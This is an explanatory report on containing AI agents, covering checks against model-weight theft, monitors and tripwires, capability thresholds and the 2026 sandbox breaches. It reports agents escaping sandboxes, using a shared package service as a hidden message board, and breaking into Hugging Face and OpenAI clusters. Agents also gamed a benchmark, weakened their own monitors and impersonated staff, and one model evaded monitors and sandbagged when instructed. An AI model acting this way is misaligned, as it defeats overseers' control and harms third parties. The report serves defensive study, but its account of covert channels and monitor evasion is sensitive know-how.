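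A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same answer. This allows a check in three steps:

1. A trusted system logs each prompt, answer and seed.
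2. A separate verification server picks some of the answers at random and recomputes what the model would have written.
3. If an answer differs too much, the security team investigates.

Recomputing an answer takes less computing time than generating it did, because the verification server already has the whole text and can check every token in a single pass. The server also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1 per cent of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, because 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99.

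Honest servers running the same model on the same input can produce different tokens. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and graphics processors change the order depending on their workload. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the server picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of tokens were uncertain in this way.

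The verifier therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly explain. If it would accept A different tokens at some position, an attacker can send at most log₂ A bits there without being flagged. Suppose it accepts two tokens at 2 per cent of positions and only one everywhere else. The average is then

0.02 × log₂ 2 + 0.98 × log₂ 1 = 0.02 bits per token.

An unchecked server with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens could send about 17 bits per token, or 860 times as much.

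Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, the verifier left less than 0.5 per cent of the information usable, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. A one-terabyte model would take over 200 days to leak, instead of one, on a link that carries a terabyte a day. The 0.5 per cent figure is an upper limit on what an attacker could send undetected with those prompts, so a real attack would probably be slower. But an attacker who could choose the prompts might leak data faster by finding some that produce more uncertain tokens.

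The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 1 per cent, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent. A company that checks a million tokens a day would get up to 10,000 false alarms a day at the first rate and 100 at the second.

The guarantee also requires that the log include everything that leaves and that the attacker be unable to choose the seeds or predict which answers the verifier will check. The verification server needs a copy of the weights too, so it must also be protected, but its limit on outgoing data can be far tighter because it only needs to send verdicts.

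Rinberg and colleagues exclude the case where the model itself puts stolen data in its answers, which matters a great deal for containing AI. Their check detects a server that has altered the model's answers by comparing the server's output with the model's. If the model itself included the stolen data, the verifier would run the same model and get the same result. A model can't normally read its own weights, but an agent working inside the developer's network might gain access to them. Only the limit on total bandwidth would then slow the theft.

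### False alarms and slow leaks

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the 2025 method as an alarm that goes off at the first token the method classes as dangerous. Warr, who works at Anthropic, was also an author of the 2025 paper, which had left open how to combine evidence from many answers. The alarm went off falsely in at least 98 per cent of runs of 250 honest answers, and it missed every attack by someone who did not know the seed.

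Their replacement keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and changes after each answer. Suppose that 10 per cent of honest answers contain a discrepancy large enough to look odd. The monitor could multiply the score by 5.5 after an odd answer and by 0.5 after any other. For an honest server, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem from 1939 then says that the chance of its ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If an attack made half of the answers odd, each pair of answers would multiply the score by 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 on average, and it would pass 200 after about eleven answers.

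The real monitor averages seven such scores and limits the total chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent. In tests on four models, it gave no false alarms and caught every attacker who lacked the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It was less effective against attackers who knew the seed. It reliably caught one of their leaks, of 0.026 bits per token, but on another model it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token in every run of 250 answers.

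These results are encouraging but preliminary. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues made their 1,000 test runs by resampling a much smaller set of answers. The guarantee also assumes that customers keep asking the same kinds of question as they did when the company calibrated the monitor, so the company might have to recalibrate it after launching a popular new feature.

An undetected leak of 0.03 bits per token is too slow to expose large model weights within a useful time, but it can quickly expose a small secret. At four bytes per token, a link limited to 10 gigabytes a day carries 2.5 billion tokens a day, so leaking 2 terabytes of weights would take more than 500 years. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

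### When the limit stops protecting the weights

Upload limits become less effective as legitimate traffic grows relative to the size of the weights, which happens when a model succeeds commercially. A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagined a 640-gigabyte model that leaks 128 bytes in each customer's session. The theft would take about 500 months at 10 million sessions a month, but only five months at a billion. A reply said that a laboratory's most capable model would quite likely send out an amount of data comparable to its weights in normal commercial use, and that the proposal makes sense only if it does. Images and video would add much more traffic than text.

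Smaller models shift the ratio in the same direction. A 30-billion-parameter model at four bits per parameter is 15 gigabytes, which would pass through a 10-gigabyte daily limit in a day and a half. If developers learn to fit dangerous capabilities into models of that size, the same limit will protect those models far less. An attacker also may not need the original weights, because they can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them. Verification would not flag the answers, since they are genuine.

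The limit also covers only the network. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave a data centre through its internet connection or on a hard drive that someone carries out. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The SL5 draft requires at least two authorised people in the most sensitive areas, but its rule for large transfers means staff will regularly carry encrypted drives out. Its security then depends on who holds the keys. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

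Some valuable secrets are so small that any useful limit on outgoing data would let them through. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. A competitor with enough computing power could use them to train its own model without stealing weights.

A model can also do harm from inside the enclave, since a short message can be dangerous. Even under the limit of 1.4 gigabytes a day, about 26 million protein sequences could leave daily.

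## Tripwires that stop work when a threshold is crossed

An upload limit is a simple tripwire because it only requires counting bytes. Most tripwires for AI have to detect something harder to measure, such as an agent trying to leave its sandbox or a model becoming capable of a serious cyberattack.

A tripwire needs a measurement, a threshold, an action to take when the measurement passes the threshold, and someone with the authority to carry out the action. Suppose the protein laboratory worries that its agent might order DNA for a toxin. A program could score each order from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to known toxins, and the laboratory could freeze the agent's account whenever a score exceeds 60. Someone must then have the authority to keep the account frozen even if the project leader wants the order to go out.

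*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the tripwire system that OpenAI uses in its own research. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

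Under this rule, a team that can't work out what happened must pause the agent. The rule's weakness is that people still have to order the pause, and some may be reluctant to interrupt their own research.

### Runtime detectors and capability thresholds

People use the word "tripwire" for two different safeguards. A runtime detector monitors an agent while it works. A capability threshold is a limit set in a company's safety policy, and the company tests whether each new model has crossed it.

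| | Runtime detector | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | What an agent is doing | What a model could do with the right tools |
| How often | Continuously, or after each turn | A few times during development |
| Usual action | Stop an agent or a training run | Require stronger safeguards, or halt development or release |
| Who acts | Software or staff on duty | The company's leaders |

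A company can estimate a detector's error rate by planting harmful runs among ordinary ones and counting how many the detector catches. It can't do this for a capability threshold, because each model crosses it at most once and there are few models.

### A million runs, ten of them harmful

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, of which ten are harmful. Its detector catches 99 per cent of harmful runs and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The expected number of alarms is

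10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 9.9 + 1,000 ≈ 1,010.

Only about ten of these alarms are real. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 505 hours, or three months of full-time work. A reviewer who has dismissed 99 alarms in a row may also not look very hard at the next one. Improving detection from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly change the workload or the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would reduce the total to about 110 alarms, of which one in eleven would be real.

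Adding a second check has a similar effect. If a slower reviewing program dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 99 per cent of the real ones, about 50 false alarms and 9.8 real ones remain, which a person can review in 30 hours. The detection rate falls slightly, from 99 per cent to 98, because the second program can dismiss real cases but can't recover any that the detector missed.

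OpenAI's monitoring follows this pattern. It tunes the classifiers to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms, and sends a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag to a reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The random sample is unlikely to catch any particular harmful run that the classifiers miss, but it can reveal a kind of misbehaviour they don't recognise. If 200 such runs took place, about ten would reach the reviewing model. Training runs for the most advanced models and activity by the company's internal coding agents go straight to that model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

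In five months, an earlier version of the monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Staff who were deliberately testing the monitor caused many of these alerts. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would have produced 20,000 alerts in twenty million runs, so this monitor raised alerts far less often than the one in the example.

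It is much harder to know what the monitor missed. It flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but a commenter on *OpenAI*, a forum post about the system, called this a low bar and asked how the monitor performed against attacks designed to evade it. OpenAI's side replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that current models seemed unable to control their written reasoning, so the monitor would probably see the plan. OpenAI's later tests of its model GPT-6 Astra made this answer less reassuring.

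### What an alarm has to stop

Suppose an agent is willing to make 100 harmful attempts, and the detector has an independent 99 per cent chance of noticing each one. If the first alarm stops the agent, its first harmful attempt passes unseen 1 per cent of the time. If alarms change nothing, the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts passes unseen is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The detector is equally accurate in both cases. In the second case, even the attempts it detects may succeed, because nobody intervenes.

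Stopping a single agent is not enough if the company runs many copies of it. The chance that at least one attempt gets past the detector is the same 63 per cent whether 100 agents try once each or staff restart one agent 100 times. An alarm therefore has to stop whatever the agents share, which may be a training run or the model itself. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

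The assumption of independence also flatters the detector. An agent that finds a method the detector doesn't recognise may get past it every time.

A correct alarm can still come too late. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning, and they then have up to 30 minutes to decide. An agent that issued a command every ten seconds could issue 360 in that hour. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order (IT之家), but this speeds up only the last step. An hour may be soon enough to cancel an order for DNA, which takes days to make and ship, but it is far too long to protect an encryption key, which can leak in a few answers. Protecting the key requires a check before the model acts, which SecurityBrief New Zealand describes only as something faster monitoring might eventually allow.

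OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The break-in happened during evaluations on which OpenAI had not been running these monitors. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they had compromised Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. The test is also easier than the next incident will be, because OpenAI strengthened the monitoring after studying this one.

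The agent must also be unable to reach the tripwire, which Guillotine's separate hardware is meant to ensure. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had weakened parts of the system that monitors them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Capability thresholds are meant to take effect before a model has done anything wrong. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A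 Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. Requiring safeguards during development is sensible because a model that can break into well-protected systems may do so while it is still in the laboratory.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks that use them; or
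- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

The definition includes no numbers. Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that recent test results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI acted on an uncertain result, which follows the same principle as pausing an agent when nobody can show that an alarm is false.

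By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It attributed the slowdown to both the Astra results and the Hugging Face breach. The threshold therefore doesn't fully explain the slowdown, and it is impossible to tell how much OpenAI would have paused if no breach had shown the danger.

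The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

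OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. For everyone else, OpenAI added monitors that can interrupt a task. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the action before the task continues, while a task run through the programming interface stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

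OpenAI could keep a model that crossed the Critical threshold, but it had to add safeguards until it judged that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This judgement can be difficult. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests on one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person who tried 20 such prompts would still have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915²⁰) if the attempts were independent. Other safeguards, such as separate classifiers and tighter limits on risky accounts, have to catch what the model doesn't refuse. The definition of Critical does not establish whether the combined safeguards are enough.

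OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework, consists of OpenAI's own leaders. The tripwire did cause costly delays in Astra's case, which is evidence that the company took it seriously. The delays are much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have cancelled a valuable release if the safeguards had remained doubtful.

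### Models that recognise a test

A tripwire that relies on tests is only as reliable as those tests. A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than usual, or deliberately underperform to hide an ability, which is called sandbagging.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. OpenAI's model o3 acted covertly in 13 per cent of tests before the training and 0.4 per cent after it. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers raised or lowered this awareness, the models acted covertly more often when it was lower. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

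Apollo later found signs of such awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 200 tests, it would have a 13 per cent chance of passing them all (0.99²⁰⁰). If it recognised 41 per cent of them, only the other 118 could reveal misbehaviour, and its chance of passing all 200 would rise to 31 per cent. The real effect could be worse, because the most serious situations are often the hardest to stage convincingly.

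One of OpenAI's main pieces of evidence for Astra's good behaviour has this problem. Using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, the company gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra's reasoning discussed how it would be graded in at least half of the cases. A model can think about its grade without suspecting a trap, and Sol did attack in the same kind of test, so something improved. But the result can't show how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising tests more often. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish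 that a model is reliable in every setting.

A related weakness of runtime detectors is that a model may be able to evade them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it underperformed without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that Astra did this on instruction and is otherwise less likely than Sol to break restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags are hard to interpret when the model is also better at avoiding them. Monitors that look only at an agent's actions may be more dependable, and Forkast reports that they work better on Astra than on Sol.

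A model that knows it is being tested can hide its abilities, but it can't fake a working attack on a hardened browser, so Astra's designation as Critical is fairly reliable. A low score is much less informative if the model can deliberately underperform. A company that applied "cannot rule out" strictly would have to treat such a model as possibly Critical until it had other evidence, perhaps from the model's internal activity.

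### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

A company can also change the threshold or the action it triggers. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required particular safeguards at each level of capability. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a "binary trigger". Anthropic (2026) removed the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February.

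Anthropic mainly argues that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, since a company that paused alone might fall behind, which would be bad for safety. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that some safeguards, such as RAND's Security Level 4, became recommendations for the whole industry, but that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

Suppose a careful company's system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 10 per cent chance, and only the system that is finished first matters. If the careful company pauses, the rival wins and the risk is 10 per cent. If it continues and has an even chance of winning, the risk is

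0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.

On these figures, pausing makes the world less safe. But a company that keeps racing may also lead both companies to take less care. If the race raised their risks to 5 and 15 per cent, continuing would also carry a 10 per cent risk, and the argument against pausing would fail. The case for dropping the pledge therefore depends on how rivals respond, which is very hard to predict. The argument is also convenient, because any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make it.

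Critics objected mainly to the broken commitment. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic abandoned several promises, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and treats the change as a question of trust. According to a forum discussion with the same title, Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A commenter there asked where he had called it empty in advance. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, in *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, described the old pledge as a promise to stop building systems the company could not control.

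Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who argued for the revision, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change, asks critics to judge it on its merits and warns against making every policy hard to change, whether good or bad. That warning is reasonable for a technical rule that turns out to be badly designed, but less persuasive for a pledge to pause, which is meant to bind a company when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. Competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge, and a pledge that lapses under competition gives outsiders little assurance.

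OpenAI's framework still requires safeguards at a fixed threshold, while Anthropic has given itself more freedom to decide how to respond. But OpenAI can change its rules too, and in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI described the new measures as tougher. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement, Semafor reports. A regulator could hold competitors to the same threshold and stop any of them from revising it when a model came close.

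## The 2026 sandbox breaches

OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026 because two barriers depended on the same piece of software. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access, and it did not intend agents on different tasks to communicate. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let many of the sandboxes share one package service, a program that keeps copies of ready-made software and downloads more on request.

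The service was partly a safety measure. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that it saved the sandboxes from having to contact public software libraries directly, and one guarded connection is easier to watch than thousands. But it also created two paths that OpenAI had not intended:

sandbox → package service → internet

one agent's sandbox → package service → another agent's sandbox

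The rule against direct internet access did not cover the first path, because the sandbox itself contacted only the service. The second path existed because the service doesn't keep its users' activity separate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Agents could leave messages there using only the permissions they needed to install software, which made the service a storage channel in Lampson's sense.

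The package service was therefore a common cause of failure. It defeated both the barrier around the agents and the barriers between them.

### From the first note to the third alert

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
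| 26–27 June | They gained administrator rights over the service | An alert went off, but OpenAI let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy use made the service crash | After a second alert, OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | They reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | |
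| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19–20 July | They took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters | After a third alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and found the connection to Hugging Face |

The problem began in training, well before the July tests. The earliest file that OpenAI knows its agents wrote to the service dates from 20 April. In May, an agent left the first note. It needed a file from a protein database that it couldn't reach, reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to answer them.

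OpenAI had three chances to intervene before the break-in. A team saw the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the messages' importance. On 27 June, responders investigating the first alert found that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

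On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained control of the service. They removed the login that all the sandboxes shared, blocked the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. But the new service still connected the sandboxes to one another and to the internet, and agents got out through it again less than two days after it came online.

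At least one of the other barriers worked. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the package service.

Once outside, agents found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally published and used them along with flaws in the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

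On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about strange activity in OpenAI's own systems revealed that OpenAI's agents were the source of the attack. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

### The 198 unsolved tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers' agents get, to measure the most its models could do.

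No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some were probably impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

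Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

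Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to find the flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have cheated successfully by submitting the flag it already had.

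The counts come largely from a record of the board itself, so they are probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. For that account, the investigators relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* notes that the investigators could not rule out lying by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report mentions.

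### Whether a data diode would have prevented it

Companies that sell data diodes have claimed that one would have prevented the breach. If OpenAI had copied the software its agents were likely to need into the research cluster through a diode pointing inward, the agents could have installed that software but could not have sent any requests out. They had to send instructions to Hugging Face's servers for days to break in, so the diode would have stopped them even if they had taken complete control of the package service.

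The diode would not have closed the second path, because all the sandboxes were on the same side of it. If agents can write to a shared store of software, or see traces of what other agents have taken from it, they can exchange messages without any connection to the internet. The agents in the sandboxes could also still have attacked OpenAI's research cluster, though with less help, since they used some material from the internet in the attack.

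The second path matters because it lets every agent benefit from one agent's discovery. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they can't communicate, the average number that get out is

1,200 × 0.001 = 1.2.

If they share a message board, the chance that at least one finds a way out is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70 per cent,

and it can then tell the rest. If they all follow, the average number that get out is 0.7 × 1,200, or about 840. Separating the agents does not reduce the 70 per cent chance of a first escape, but it makes a mass escape far less likely.

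A better design would combine the diode with a separate, read-only copy of the software for each run, so that agents shared nothing they could change. The agents might still signal to each other through the hardware, as OpenAI's agents did in its later tests. Someone would also have to predict which software the agents needed, and any task that needed other software would fail.

The design would also have to keep agents that need the live internet in a separate cluster. OpenAI gave some of its agents web access through a controlled connection, and on 26 May agents used that connection to set up a relay on an outside site. Scores and transcripts would also need a path out, and the diode makers' claim doesn't cover how to control that path.

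A read-only connection is a weaker safeguard than a diode because, on an ordinary network, a computer has to send a request before it can read a page, and the request carries some information out. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts left on public websites by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, although their environment was supposed to prevent them from writing to the internet.

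### Breaches with other causes

EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against treating the summer's breaches as repeats of a single failure. In some of them, the agents did not have to defeat a barrier.

| Case | What was supposed to limit the agents | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No direct internet access | A shared service had access |
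| Anthropic's tests | A simulated network | Somebody had left it connected to the internet |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | The task itself, with the internet deliberately available | Agents went beyond the task |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A network filter and an automatic shutdown | The filter had a gap and the shutdown failed |
| Trajectory Labs, October | At first very little, then a series of network blocks | Agents found ways around the blocks |

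After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found that six had led to break-ins at three real organisations, according to TheBlaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). The security company Irregular had built simulated networks for such tests, and some of those networks were mistakenly connected to the real internet.

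In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. Claude broke into the real company's systems and continued after seeing evidence that they were real. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must still be part of the test. In another run, the model Mythos 5 concluded that it wasn't on the real internet, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. Harmful code that it had published then ran on 15 real systems.

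Realistic simulations are meant to make tests more informative, but these cases show that an agent that has learned to expect them may mistake a real company for a fake one.

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July. AISI wanted to know what the models could do with the resources of a human attacker, so it deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

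In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI stresses that this was "not a case of a model escaping", and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. The institute's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Agents can use any site they can all reach as a message board, even if their sandboxes aren't directly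 connected.

OpenAI's September incident tested the defences it had added after July. A model in training got around a network filter through a supporting service and contacted a public chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, compared with about 11 days in July. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*.

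### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October, the safety company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them to find official answers to problems that didn't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and told them never to give up. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that month in which agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff. The agents did not get any private data.

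TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* gives a fuller chronology. On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's website for administrators' passwords and confidential test records. Epoch noticed and gave them a way to write to its employees. It received 487 messages in three hours, some from agents posing as Epoch staff. Trajectory Labs learned what had happened from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

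The two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were using a copy and reached the real one. Trajectory Labs blocked their route, but the agents found another. It then added a filter to block direct connections, but an agent retrieved public pages through an outside service. The agents had also turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, three months after OpenAI's agents did the same.

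Press reports describe the agents as versions of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but this identification comes from Trajectory Labs, and Epoch did not check it independently. The incident is therefore better evidence about the container than about any particular model. Each new block closed one route but left the rest of the network available, so the agents only had to find a route that nobody had closed.

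Trajectory Labs admitted mistakes, including running the first tests without Epoch's consent. It now recommends complete isolation for this kind of evaluation, even when it doesn't test cybersecurity, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Geekweek Interia's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November.

### OpenAI's plan of action

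On 20 July, OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym and cut off outgoing traffic from the test sandboxes. It then removed the package service from that environment. This closed both paths, which rebuilding the service two weeks earlier had not done.

The longer plan, published on 26 August, assumes that agents will sometimes take over a sandbox, a service or a whole machine. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, so that breaking one does not give access to the internet. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share, and wants to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network rules. It is adding decoys, which can expose an intruder because legitimate work does not involve touching them.

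A new OpenAI procedure will also specify which signs of misbehaviour staff must report, who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. This is a sensible response to the events of June and July, when people noticed the problem but nobody with enough information stopped the tests. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the staff it alerts do not respond. The failed shutdown in September shows why OpenAI has to test such controls as thoroughly as the monitors.

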